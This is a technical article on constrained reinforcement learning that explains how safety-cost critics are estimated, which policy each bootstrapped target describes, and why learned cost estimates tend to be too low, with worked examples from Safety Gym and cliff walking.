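# Estimating the safety cost of the policy actually executed in constrained reinforcement learning

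## Safety costs, cost limits and the policy they refer to

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the total reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the safety cost, which marks harm or rule-breaking at each step. The agent should collect as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost, on average, below a fixed limit. The total cost of a given way of behaving isn't known in advance, so the algorithm estimates it, usually with a neural network. If that estimate describes a different way of behaving from the one that actually runs, the agent may exceed the limit even when the estimate is below it.

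*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) introduced Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks. In one task, a robot drives to a series of goal positions on a floor dotted with hazards. The hazards are circles that the robot should not enter but physically can, so the quickest route often runs through one. The robot earns reward for approaching and reaching goals. It incurs a cost of 1 on every step it spends in a hazard and 0 otherwise. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the designer sets a cost limit of 25, the robot may spend up to 25 steps per episode inside hazards, on average.

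Ray and colleagues argue against subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward because a designer cannot work out before training which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the robot is unsafe, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. With a cost limit, the designer specifies the safety requirement directly and the algorithm finds the penalty weight. Meeting the limit can greatly reduce reward. Across the 18 constrained tasks in the suite, a standard algorithm with an adaptive penalty cut the excess cost over the limit to under 3% of the unconstrained version's, but earned only about a quarter of its reward.

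### Whose cost?

The formal description of such a problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states (here, where the robot and the hazards are), actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit d. A policy, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its expected cumulative cost is

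J_c(π) = E_π[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ]

where c₀, c₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps, and E_π averages over starting positions, chance events and the policy's own choices. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less; with γ = 1 the formula gives the plain episode total. In the definition that Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, use, a policy is feasible if J_c(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest expected reward.

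A robot that spends 25 steps in hazards every episode has the same expected cost, J_c, as one that spends 250 steps there in every tenth episode and none in the others. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) criticises expected-cost limits because they don't distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones. The objection is fair, but it concerns the choice of limit. Using an expected-cost limit still requires estimating the expected cost of the right policy.

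To choose between actions, the algorithm needs a finer measure than J_c. The cost action-value Q_c^π(s,a) is the expected cumulative cost of taking action a in state s and following π from then on. An action's cost is therefore undefined until π is specified. For example, if the robot is one step short of a hazard, driving forward one step brings it to the edge. If the policy that takes over next turns aside, the expected cumulative cost is 0. If that policy drives straight across and the crossing takes ten steps, the cost is about 10.

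In *CRPO*, Xu, Liang and Lan (2021) express J_c(π) as the average of Q_c^π over starting states and the first actions π would choose. Averaging over another policy's first actions instead gives the cost of following that policy for one step and π afterwards.

At least three policies can be in play at once:

- The behaviour policy collected the data.
- The target policy is the one whose cost the estimate is meant to describe.
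- The deployed policy actually chooses the actions when the system is in use, including any filter or fallback on top.

For the robot, these might be the controller that produced last month's stored logs, the network now in training, and that network with an emergency brake attached. *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes training a bidding policy for an advertising platform. The platform ran one fixed policy for a week, which generated 51.2 million records, before allowing an update from the accumulated data. Each new policy was therefore deployed on the basis of records from earlier policies.

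Some filters replace the action a policy network proposes with the nearest one predicted to be safe, and others let a human override it. A cost critic trained on the network's proposed actions does not estimate the cost of the network and filter together. Methods based on reachability use another policy, the safest one possible from each state, whether or not anyone plans to run it.

We can check whether the current policy meets the limit d by running it and adding up the costs, if the policy stays fixed for whole episodes. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (Lim and Yoo, 2026) studies training in which many simulated copies run side by side and the policy changes every few steps, long before an episode ends. The total for a finished episode then includes costs from actions that earlier policies took. Those actions also determined the positions from which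 the current policy continued, so discarding the old costs does not fully correct the total.

### The training loop

Most of the methods at issue are actor-critic methods. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned function that predicts the consequences of its actions. In the constrained setting there are two critics, one for reward and one for cost. The usual way to combine them is the Lagrangian, which turns the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by means of an adjustable weight λ ≥ 0, the Lagrange multiplier:

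min over λ ≥ 0, max over π, of E[ Q_r^π(s,a) − λ( Q_c^π(s,a) − d ) ]

The algorithm is called a primal-dual method because it alternates between improving the policy (the primal variable) and adjusting λ (the dual variable).

1. The robot acts, and the algorithm stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state.
2. The critics learn from these records. The cost critic moves its prediction for a state and action towards the cost just observed plus its own discounted prediction for the next state, a procedure known as bootstrapping. That next prediction requires a next action, and whoever chooses the action decides which policy the critic describes.
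3. The actor shifts towards actions with a high value of Q_r − λQ_c.
4. The multiplier moves with the gap between estimated cost and limit: λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_c − d)), where Ĵ_c is the estimate and η a small step size.

When the estimate exceeds the limit, λ rises and the actor puts more emphasis on avoiding hazards. When the estimate falls below the limit, λ shrinks and the emphasis shifts back to reaching goals. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also updates λ during deployment, starting from zero each time and adjusting it after every episode based on that episode's cost. The deployed policy in the tenth episode therefore differs from the one in the first, even though the network weights have not changed.

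The loop can make cost and λ oscillate even when every estimate is exact. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that λ adds up past gaps between cost and the limit d, which engineers call integral control. λ keeps rising while cost is above d, so it peaks at about the time cost returns to d and then pushes cost lower than necessary. Many intermediate policies break the limit during these oscillations. In their experiments, adding terms for the current gap and its rate of change reduced the oscillations considerably.

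An algorithm that solved for λ fully at each round would do worse than one that adjusts it in small steps. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that, for a fixed policy with mean cost c, the multiplier's objective is λ(d − c), which is linear in λ. It is minimized at λ = 0 when c is below d and at the largest permitted λ when c is above d. Oscillation around the cost limit therefore does not prove that the cost critic is bad.

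### Why a small cost error matters more than a small reward error

Suppose the true cost of the robot's current policy is 27 per episode, the limit is 25, and the estimate is 24. The estimate is off by 11%, which is respectable for a learned value function. But the fourth step of the loop computes 24 − 25 = −1 and lowers λ, when it should have raised λ because the true gap is +2. The actor then gives hazards less weight, and the true cost rises.

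If the estimate stays 3 too low, λ settles only when the estimate reaches the limit of 25, at which point the robot's true cost is 28. A persistent underestimate therefore produces a violation of the same size. If the estimate stays 3 too high, the robot settles at a true cost of 22, which is safe but forgoes some reward.

Errors in reward estimates do less harm than errors in cost estimates. If two routes are truly worth 10 and 8 and the reward critic estimates 7 and 5, the actor still picks the better one. Wu and colleagues note that a reward estimate far from the truth can still improve the policy if it ranks the actions correctly, whereas the multiplier update compares the cost estimate with an absolute threshold.

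Subtracting 3 from every value of Q_c does not change the actor's choice in step 3, because every action gains the same 3λ. In the basic loop, this uniform error causes harm only through its effect on the multiplier λ. The error can still cause harm in an algorithm without a multiplier, such as CRPO by Xu and colleagues. CRPO takes a step towards more reward if the estimated cost is within the limit plus a small tolerance, and a step towards less cost otherwise. With an estimate of 24, it would take the reward step.

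Random error matters less than persistent error. Suppose single-episode costs are normally distributed with mean 27 and standard deviation 15. One episode then falls below the limit of 25 about 45% of the time, and the mean of ten does so about a third of the time, so λ will often move in the wrong direction. These errors largely cancel over many updates, but a bias does not. The usual bias makes the policy look safer than it is, because an actor that keeps seeking low predicted costs tends to find the places where the critic's predictions are too low.

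Some recent methods update the multiplier λ without the critic, so that critic error does not affect it directly. Li, Kim and Herbert (2026), in *Constrained Flow Policy Updates*, use the average cost of up to ten recently completed episodes instead. This is a sensible precaution, but the episodes may come from slightly older policies, and the actor still learns from the critic. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a baseline in which λ followed the measured episode cost. The only possible values for the cost critic were between 0 and 100, but its predictions drifted to about −800, and the robot's reward collapsed. The remedy was to forbid negative predictions.

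### Discounted critics and undiscounted limits

In practice, the estimate and the limit are often in different units. Designers state limits as undiscounted episode totals, like the 25 steps in hazards, while critics usually predict discounted cost. At γ = 0.99, a cost 100 steps ahead counts for 37% of its undiscounted value, and one 500 steps ahead for less than 1%. Lim and Yoo state that the limit must be on the same scale as J_c.

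The usual conversion for an episode of H steps is

d_γ = d × (1 − γ^H) / ((1 − γ)H)

With d = 25, H = 1,000 and γ = 0.99, the term γ^H is negligible, the denominator is 10, and the limit becomes 2.5 in discounted units. Without this conversion, limiting the critic's discounted estimate to 25 would allow about 250 steps in hazards per episode instead of the intended 25.

Converted to critic units, the earlier example has a true cost of 2.7, an estimate of 2.4 and a limit of 2.5. A critic whose outputs can range from 0 to 100 therefore has to be accurate to within a few tenths for λ to move in the right direction.

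The derivation in *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) also assumes that unsafe steps occur uniformly over the episode, which need not hold, and Li and colleagues call the converted limit only a scale calibration. The table gives two versions of the discounted cost for three robots that each spend exactly 25 steps in hazards. The first is calculated from the first step of the episode, as in the definition of J_c. The second is an average over all the states that the robot passes through, with costs counted up to the end of the episode.

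| When the 25 unsafe steps occur | Discounted cost from the start | Average over visited states |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly through the episode | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| In the first 25 steps | 22.2 | 0.30 |
| In the last 25 steps | 0.001 | 2.50 |

All three robots have a total cost exactly at the limit of 25. But when discounted from the start, the second robot's cost is nearly nine times the converted limit of 2.5, and the third's is almost zero. A robot that incurred no cost for 500 steps and then stayed in a hazard for the other 500 would score about 0.65, which is below the converted limit, even though its total cost is twenty times what is permitted. Wu and colleagues' constraint averages over visited states, which easily detects that robot's violation but understates early harm. Even a perfect critic of the right policy can therefore produce an estimate on the wrong side of the limit.

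## Five rules for updating a cost estimate and the policy each one describes

The next action in a cost critic's bootstrapped target has to come from some policy. Call that policy μ. The target is then

y = c + γ Σ μ(a′|s′) Q_c(s′,a′)

where c is the observed cost, s′ is the next state, and the sum weights each possible next action a′ by the probability that μ takes it. The same formula trains Q_c(s′,a′), so that value already contains an action from μ at the following state, and so on. Written out in full, the target is c + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …, with μ choosing every action after the first. Once the updates settle, the critic holds the cost of following μ, whatever policy the designer meant to evaluate.

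### The five targets

Five choices of μ matter for safety costs.

1. The average over the current policy's next actions: y = c + γ Σ π(a′|s′) Q_c(s′,a′). This is expected SARSA, and it describes the current policy π.
2. The next action recorded in the data: y = c + γ Q_c(s′, a′_data). This is SARSA, and it describes the behaviour policy, which collected the data.
3. The minimum over next actions: y = c + γ min Q_c(s′,a′). It describes a best-case policy that minimises cost at every later step and ignores reward.
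4. The maximum over next actions: y = c + γ max Q_c(s′,a′). It describes a worst-case policy that does as much harm as it can.
5. The greedy action: y = c + γ Q_c(s′,a*), where a* is the action with the highest reward value Q_r, or the highest penalised value Q_r − λQ_c. It describes a policy that always takes a*.

The names come from algorithms for learning reward. SARSA stands for the state, action, reward, next state and next action used in each update. Q-learning takes the maximum over next actions because it estimates the value of the policy that earns the most reward. When Q-learning is adapted to cost, keeping the maximum makes the critic describe the most harmful policy available, while replacing it with a minimum makes the critic describe the most careful one. With exact values, the cost of every other policy lies between these two.

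Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, report that Q-learning-style methods use the minimum target while the policy is violating its constraint. That is a bad time to switch to a best-case estimate. The minimum is too low for any policy that sometimes takes a costlier action, even without noise in the critic, and noise lowers it further. The minimum is suitable for checking whether any policy could stay within the remaining budget, which is how Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) use it in *Beyond Hard Constraints*.

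### One junction, five answers

Suppose a robot reaches a junction with three routes. The detour has a future cost of 0, the shortcut 8, and the route across the hazards 20. Their future rewards are 6, 10 and 9, so the shortcut has the highest reward. The deployed policy takes the detour or the shortcut with equal probability. The stored data come from an older controller, which took the detour 80% of the time and the other two routes 10% each. The cost limit is 3. For simplicity, the step into the junction has a cost of 0 and γ = 1.

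At the junction, all five rules give the same values, 0, 8 and 20, because the action is already specified. They disagree one step earlier, where the target must use a single number for the whole junction. The last column shows this estimate, recalculated after the policy has changed to take the shortcut only a quarter of the time.

| Next action in the target | Calculation | Estimate | After the policy changes |
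|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the current policy | ½ × 0 + ½ × 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Recorded in the data | 0.8 × 0 + 0.1 × 8 + 0.1 × 20 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Minimum | lowest of 0, 8, 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum | highest of 0, 8, 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Greedy for reward | cost of the shortcut | 8 | 8 |

The true cost of the original policy is 4, which exceeds the limit of 3, so the multiplier λ should rise. The recorded-action estimate is 2.8, just under the limit, so λ falls instead. That estimate is accurate for the old controller, which did meet the limit. More records from that controller would make the estimate more precise but would not bring it closer to 4.

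When the policy changes, the true cost falls to 2, which is within the limit. The other four estimates do not change. Two of them, 2.8 and 0, are now on the correct side of the limit, but only by luck, because they would have been the same if the policy had become more dangerous. A quick way to check an implementation is to hold the data and the critic fixed, change the policy's action probabilities, and recompute the targets. If none of the targets changes, the critic is evaluating some other policy.

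A wrong target can also mislead the actor directly. Suppose that, one step before the junction, the robot could turn onto a side road with a guaranteed cost of 3. Under the original policy the junction costs 4, so the side road has the lower cost, but a critic with the minimum target estimates the junction's cost as 0 and steers the actor towards it. After the policy changes, the junction costs 2 and becomes the better choice, but a critic with the maximum target estimates its cost as 20 and steers the actor away. These errors change the actor's choice because they affect only the junction's estimate. The side road involves no later choices, so its estimate is correct under either target, whereas a uniform error in Q_c would shift both estimates equally.

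If the multiplier λ keeps using the minimum target, the cost estimate stays at 0, λ falls to zero, and the robot takes the shortcut every time, at a true cost of 8. The recorded-action target has the same result if the dataset never changes. With the maximum target, the estimate stays at 20, λ keeps rising, and the robot always takes the detour, which is safe but gives a reward of only 6. The best policy within the limit takes the shortcut three times in eight, with an average cost of exactly 3 and an average reward of 7.5.

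The greedy target behaves differently once it includes the penalty. When λ is below 0.5, the shortcut has the highest penalised value and the estimate is 8. Above 0.5, the detour has the highest value and the estimate drops to 0. No value of λ gives an estimate of 3, although a policy with a true cost of 3 exists. If the robot always takes the top-scoring action, the jump is accurate, because its true cost also jumps between 8 and 0. If it chooses at random with gradually shifting probabilities, the estimate is for a different policy from the one it is following.

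*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) describes an algorithm for which the greedy target is the right one. Its agent learns one estimate of reward and another of risk, the probability of ending in an error state. It acts greedily on a score equal to ξ times the reward estimate minus the risk estimate, where ξ is an adjustable weight. Both estimates bootstrap from the action with the best score, so the risk estimate describes the greedy policy, which is the policy the method produces for use.

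Learning starts at ξ = 0, where the score is the negative of risk and the greedy target is the same as the minimum target. The algorithm then raises ξ in steps until the risk in some state exceeds the permitted level. After each step, the agent keeps learning until the greedy policy is reasonably stable, so the risk estimate has time to adjust.

The test used a 6 × 6 grid in which 21% of moves went in the wrong direction and the permitted risk was 0.13. The minimum-risk policy had a mean value of 0.442 and the unconstrained policy 0.46. The search stopped between these two policies, at ξ = 0.64. The method considers only deterministic policies, partly to keep the agent predictable. At the junction, that restriction would leave only the detour, which would earn 1.5 less reward than the best mixture.

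### Off-policy data and off-policy targets

The term "off-policy" can refer to the data or to the target. Only an off-policy target changes which policy's cost the critic estimates, so a critic can learn from another policy's data and still estimate the current policy's cost.

Expected SARSA can estimate the current policy's cost from stored transitions, even if an earlier policy produced them. Each transition contains a state, an action, a cost and a next state. Once the state and action are fixed, the cost and next state depend only on the environment, so the transition is equally valid for the current policy. At the next state, the algorithm averages the cost estimates over the current policy's action probabilities rather than using the logged next action.

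Suppose the old controller left 100 records at the junction. The critic learns a cost of 0 from the 80 detours, 8 from the 10 shortcuts and 20 from the 10 reckless crossings. Weighting these costs by the deployed policy's probabilities of ½, ½ and 0 gives an estimate of 4. If the policy's probabilities change to ¾, ¼ and 0, the same records give 2. Fresh data would not correct a wrong target, however. The minimum target would still give 0 even if every record came from the current policy.

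The argument holds for targets that use one recorded step, but some algorithms add up several recorded costs before they bootstrap. The behaviour policy chose the actions between the first one and the bootstrap, so the estimate partly reflects that policy unless the algorithm reweights the records.

Averaging over next actions also reduces noise. On fresh data, SARSA and expected SARSA have the same mean target, but at the junction each SARSA target is either 0 or 8, while expected SARSA uses 4 every time. van Seijen, Van Hasselt and colleagues (2009) proved in *A theoretical and empirical analysis of Expected Sarsa* that the averaged version converges under the same conditions as SARSA, and showed that its updates have lower variance. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, which allows the largest possible learning rate. With continuous actions, such as steering angles, the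 average usually can't be computed exactly, so many algorithms sample one or more actions from the current policy instead. Sampling adds some noise back, but the result is still an estimate of the current policy's cost.

Current off-policy methods use the cost critic in much this way. *SGPC* (Liu, Zhang and Cong, 2026) gives the losses for algorithms such as SAC-Lag and TD3-Lag, which add a Lagrange multiplier to two standard off-policy learners. The actor and multiplier losses both take states from a replay buffer of past transitions and evaluate the critic at the current policy's action in each state. The current policy should therefore be used both to choose that action and to compute the critic's training target. If the target uses another policy, the result estimates the cost of following the current policy for one step and the other policy afterwards. The replayed states also reflect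 where older policies went, so even an exact Q_c^π averaged over them need not equal J_c(π).

Expected SARSA from old data also needs adequate coverage. If the old controller had never taken the shortcut, the critic's cost estimate for it would be a guess extrapolated from other situations. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, include this same target for a fixed dataset in what they call a naive approach. They warn that its values can be wrong when the policy goes outside the data, with no new experience to correct them.

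The critic also has to fit its targets accurately. Liu and colleagues take the critic's average prediction on a batch of stored states, subtract the average discounted cost of episodes from the current training epoch, and then subtract the result from the critic's output. During actor training, they use this corrected value to look for a nearby action with a lower predicted violation. They acknowledge that the correction is a heuristic, because the two averages cover different states and different amounts of remaining time.

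Recent costs are a good check on the overall level of the estimate. But the correction is a single number, and subtracting it from every prediction cannot change which of two actions has the lower predicted cost. If a critic predicts a cost of 0 for the junction and 3 for the side road, the junction's prediction will still be 3 lower after the correction.

### Cliff walking

Cliff walking is the textbook demonstration of how the target matters. The agent moves on a grid 4 squares high and 12 wide. It starts in the bottom-left corner, the goal is in the bottom-right corner, and the ten squares between them are a cliff. Each step earns −1, except that stepping onto the cliff earns −100 and sends the agent back to the start. The episode continues until the agent reaches the goal, and there is no discounting. The agent is ε-greedy with ε = 0.1, so at each step it picks one of the four moves at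 random with probability 0.1 and otherwise takes the move with the highest estimated value.

Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, which runs along the edge of the cliff, takes 13 steps and has a return of −13. SARSA learned a longer path through the upper part of the grid. Over 500 episodes, after the early learning, SARSA's return was roughly −25 per episode and Q-learning's was roughly −50. Q-learning did worse despite learning the better path because its agent kept exploring, and some of the random moves took it over the edge.

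In each of the ten squares above the cliff, exploration gives the agent a 2.5% chance of stepping down. It therefore falls at least once in about a quarter of its episodes, and about 0.35 times per episode on average. Each fall loses 100 points, so falls account for most of the difference between the return of −13 predicted by Q-learning's values and the −50 that the agent collects.

Cliff walking has no separate safety cost, but counting each fall as a cost of 1 adds one. A cost critic that bootstraps from Q-learning's greedy action would then predict 0 falls per episode for the edge path, while the exploring agent averages 0.35. With a limit of 0.1, λ would shrink towards zero even though the agent was falling more than three times as often as permitted. Expected SARSA would include the 2.5% chance of falling at each square and correctly predict 0.35.

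Q-learning's values are correct for an agent that has stopped exploring. If the designer gradually lowers ε to zero, both methods end up on the edge path and the discrepancy disappears. Until then, the greedy target gives the cost of a policy the agent may run later, not the cost it incurs while exploring during training.

Over the first 100 episodes on the same grid, expected SARSA outperformed both other methods at every learning rate tried. In much longer runs with large learning rates, SARSA's values diverged and its policy got worse, while expected SARSA stayed stable. SARSA describes the right policy here, so this instability came from the noise of sampling one next action at a time.

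### Expected SARSA in Safety Modulated Policy Optimization

Zhang and Guo (2025) argue explicitly in *Safety Modulation* for using expected SARSA on costs. Their method, Safety Modulated Policy Optimization (SMPO), trains a cost critic alongside the policy. They reason that the agent chooses its actions to earn reward, and that costs are a by-product returned by the environment. Because the agent isn't trying to maximise cost, they conclude that the cost update should average over the policy's own actions rather than take the maximum, as Q-learning does.

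The average is the right choice because SMPO samples its actions from the policy network, so only an average over that network's probabilities describes what it does. The argument that reward drives the actions is weaker. It rules out the maximum, but it would equally support bootstrapping from the action with the highest reward, which is the greedy target and gives 8 at the junction. It is also not quite true that reward alone drives SMPO's actions, because the method changes the reward according to predicted cost.

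SMPO has no Lagrange multiplier. At each step it adds the cost incurred so far in the episode to the critic's prediction of future cost, giving an estimated total T, and multiplies the reward by

f = b^d / (b^d − 1) × (1 − b^(T − d))

With b = 3 and d = 25, as in the experiments, the weight is close to 1 for most of the range and then falls steeply. It is 0.67 at a total of 24, 0 at 25, −2 at 26 and −8 at 27. A robot with a true total of 27 and an estimate of 24 would keep two thirds of its reward instead of receiving a heavy penalty.

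The experiments covered six Safety Gym tasks with three runs each. SMPO kept episode costs close to the limit of 25 and earned more reward than the two other safe methods that roughly respected it. For the first 50 training epochs, SMPO used a relaxed limit that fell gradually from 50 to 25, partly because the critic is unreliable early on. Zhang and Guo removed several components in turn to measure their effect, but they did not try a different bootstrapped target. The results show that a method with expected SARSA can work, but not how much of its success is due to that choice.

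Two other parts of SMPO can make the estimate wrong again. One is a regularisation term, which Zhang and Guo add to prevent overestimation of future risk. The critic minimises

(Q_c − y)² + 0.1 × Q_c²

For a given target y, the minimum is at Q_c = y/1.1, about 9% below the target. A single error of this size would be tolerable, but the critic bootstraps from its own reduced estimates, so the underestimation compounds. Ignoring discounting, a correct estimate of 4 at the junction becomes 3.6 one step earlier and 2.7 four steps earlier, which is below the limit of 3.

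The effect is larger over a long episode. Dividing by 1.1 at every step turns a discount factor of 0.99 into an effective 0.9, so the critic's horizon is about 10 steps instead of 100. For the robot whose 25 unsafe steps are spread evenly through the episode, the regularised critic would settle at about 0.23 instead of 2.5. This assumes that the critic can fit each state separately. A neural network won't match the calculation exactly, but regularisation always pulls its estimate towards zero, which is dangerous when estimating a safety cost.

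Without the regulariser, SMPO's reward was lower for much of training but reached a similar level by the end. On the harder of the two tasks tested, both reward and cost also varied more between runs. The regulariser evidently steadies learning, but the comparison tracked episode reward and cost, not the critic's error. SMPO can tolerate a critic that underestimates cost because T also includes the costs already incurred. As these costs approach 25 during an episode, they lower the weight whatever the critic predicts. The penalty then takes effect only after the robot has used most of its cost budget.

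SMPO also clips the critic's prediction to the range from 0 to d before computing the weight. Zhang and Guo do this to avoid overestimates and numerical overflow, since 3 raised to a large power can exceed what a computer can store. With γ = 0.99 and d = 25, the limit corresponds to about 29 consecutive steps in a hazard. Any action that leads to more than that gets the same clipped prediction as one that leaves the robot there for good. At the junction, where the limit is 3, the shortcut and the reckless route would both count as 3. If the robot had incurred no cost so far, both would get a weight of 0, so the reckless route would carry no penalty.

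SMPO clips only the value that goes into the weight and trains the critic on unclipped targets, so this error does not spread backwards from state to state. An algorithm that clipped inside the target would do worse, because it would estimate the original policy's cost as 1.5 (the average of 0 and 3), half the limit, when the true cost is 4. In SMPO, the regulariser may make the clip redundant. If every future step were unsafe, the true discounted cost would be 100, but the regularised critic would settle at about 9, below the 25 at which clipping begins.

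## How minimising a learned cost makes it too low, and the corrections

A cost critic that bootstraps from the current policy's actions estimates the right quantity, but its estimates still tend to be too low, because training the actor to minimise them favours actions whose cost the critic underestimates.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, found that Q-learning's value estimates for reward are systematically too high because it takes the maximum of several noisy estimates. A safe agent's predicted cost is systematically too low for a similar reason, since the agent prefers the minimum of several noisy cost estimates.

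### Why the lowest estimate is too low

Suppose a robot can steer left or right, and both actions have a true future cost of 5. The critic's error on each action is +2 or −2 with equal probability, independently of the other, so each estimate is either 3 or 7. The four equally likely pairs of estimates are (3, 3), (3, 7), (7, 3) and (7, 7). The lower estimate is 3 in three of these pairs and 7 in the fourth, so it averages 4, which is 1 below the true cost, even though the estimate for each action is correct on average.

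More actions make this worse. With n equally costly actions and the same errors, the expected minimum is 3 + 4/2ⁿ, which is 3.25 for four actions. In general, the minimum is never greater than the estimate for any one action. Averaging over the errors ε_a, which have mean zero, gives

E[ min_a ( Q_c(s,a) + ε_a ) ] ≤ min_a Q_c(s,a)

The right-hand side is the cost of the best available action, but the robot may not take that action. Suppose the true cost is now 8 for steering right and still 5 for steering left.

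| Estimate for left | Estimate for right | Action chosen | Predicted cost | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | left | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | left | 3 | 5 |
| 7 | 6 | right | 6 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | left | 7 | 5 |
| Average | | | 4.75 | 5.75 |

The average prediction is 0.25 below the true minimum of 5, but 1 below the cost that the robot incurs. A cost limit applies to the policy that runs, so the inequality understates the problem. The bias comes from actions whose costs are close enough for errors to reorder them. If steering right cost 10, errors of this size could never change the choice, and the average prediction would be correct.

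### An actor that never computes a minimum

Most constrained actor-critic methods do not take an explicit minimum. Their actor gradually shifts probability towards actions with a better score, which has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose both actions cost 5 again, and the policy starts by choosing each half the time. Its predicted cost is then correct on average. One update then raises the probability of the cheaper-looking action to three quarters whenever the two estimates differ. In those cases the predicted cost becomes ¾ × 3 + ¼ × 7 = 4. When the estimates match, it is still 3 or 7, with an average of 5. The overall average is 4.5, so one partial step produces half of the full bias.

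Gao and colleagues make the general argument by adapting a proof from TD3, a standard off-policy algorithm. Imagine two small updates from the same policy, one that follows the learned critic and one that follows the true costs. Call the resulting policies L and T. Then:

predicted cost of L ≤ predicted cost of T ≤ true cost of T ≤ true cost of L

The outer two inequalities hold because each update lowers the quantity it follows. The middle one assumes that the learned critic is not too high for T on average. A critic that starts out 3 too high everywhere violates this assumption. The argument therefore shows that minimisation pushes predictions down relative to the truth, but not that every cost critic is too low.

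The size of the underestimate depends on the Lagrange multiplier λ. Suppose the two actions also have equal true rewards, and the reward critic makes independent errors of +1 or −1. At λ = 0, the actor ignores predicted cost, and the cost estimate for the chosen action averages 5. At λ = 0.1, a gap of 4 between the cost estimates counts for only 0.4, so the actor uses predicted cost only to break ties between reward estimates, and the average is 4.5. At λ = 1, the cost gap always outweighs the reward gap, and the average is 4. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as the algorithm emphasises safety more. Part of the fall in predicted cost after λ rises comes from this selection effect, so λ can start to shrink before the true cost is within the limit.

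Bootstrapping adds the discounted error of the next state to each state's own error. If selection lowers the value of every state by δ, the total error is therefore δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at γ = 0.99. A bias of 0.01 per step would become 1, or 40% of the limit, since 25 unsafe steps convert to 2.5 in discounted units.

This is a worst case, because it assumes that new experience never corrects the critic. If an underestimated cost leads the robot to take an action, the robot incurs the true cost and the critic can learn from it. But by then the robot has already caused the harm, and the actor may move on to the next underestimated action. According to *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025), bootstrapping exploitatively from imperfect estimates in this way can bias reward values throughout training.

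### What the measurements show

Wu and colleagues measured the error in the cost predictions of SAC-Lag, an off-policy method. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 test episodes, averaged the discounted costs, and compared the average with the critic's prediction. On both example tasks, the prediction was far too low, and the policy did poorly at satisfying its constraint.

SAC-Lag learns from stored data collected by older policies, which might explain its low cost estimates. Gao and colleagues therefore provide a more informative test, using two methods that learn from the current policy's own fresh data: Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts the size of each policy change, and the PID Lagrangian method of Stooke and colleagues. With 1,000 episodes per comparison, they found that both methods' critics consistently and significantly underestimated the cost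 across several environments, so fresh data alone do not remove the problem.

Small errors take more test episodes to detect. If the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 15, the standard error of the average is 1.5 over 100 episodes and about 0.5 over 1,000. Either is precise enough to detect a severe underestimate, but 100 episodes could not reliably distinguish a true cost of 26 from a limit of 25.

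Minimisation may not be the only cause of the low estimates in either comparison. A new network's predictions usually start near zero, while the true cost is positive, so a critic's estimate can be too low before the actor has minimised anything. A critic can also lag behind a policy whose cost is rising. However, more training on the same data does not seem to help. When Wu and colleagues tried 1, 10 and 20 network updates per environment step on two tasks, the extra updates raised the rewards of the competing off-policy methods but did not improve their constraint satisfaction.

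*Enhancing Off-Policy Constrained Reinforcement Learning through Adaptive Ensemble C Estimation*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, comes closest to a controlled test. They trained a simulated one-legged robot with a speed limit, holding λ at 0, 0.1, 0.5 or 1, and compared predicted with true cost. The critic overestimated cost at some values of λ and underestimated it at others. This supports the idea that how strongly training penalises cost affects the bias, but it also counts against any correction that assumes the estimate is always too low.

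### The lower or the higher of two critics

TD3 reduces overestimated rewards by training two critics and using the lower estimate. For costs, the corresponding correction uses the higher estimate. The table applies several rules to the robot whose two actions both cost 5, with two critics that make independent errors of +2 or −2. In the middle column, the action is chosen without using the critics. In the last column, the actor chooses the action with the lower combined estimate.

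| Estimate used | Action fixed in advance | Actor chooses the lowest |
|---|---|---|
| One critic | 5 | 4 |
| Lower of two | 4 | 3.25 |
| Mean of two | 5 | 4.25 |
| Mean plus half a standard deviation | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| Higher of two | 6 | 5.25 |

Averaging two critics' estimates reduces the bias only slightly, because the actor then minimises the average. Using the lower estimate increases the bias. Using the higher estimate gives a result slightly above the true cost on average, but it is still often too low. In 7 cases out of 16, both critics underestimate the cost of the same action, the actor chooses that action, and even the higher estimate is 3.

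Real critics also share errors, because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data. If two critics made identical errors, every rule in the table would give the same result as one critic. Gao and colleagues used the higher of two critics' estimates with the PID Lagrangian method on two navigation tasks. This reduced the underestimation but did not eliminate it, which they attribute to the remaining correlation between the networks.

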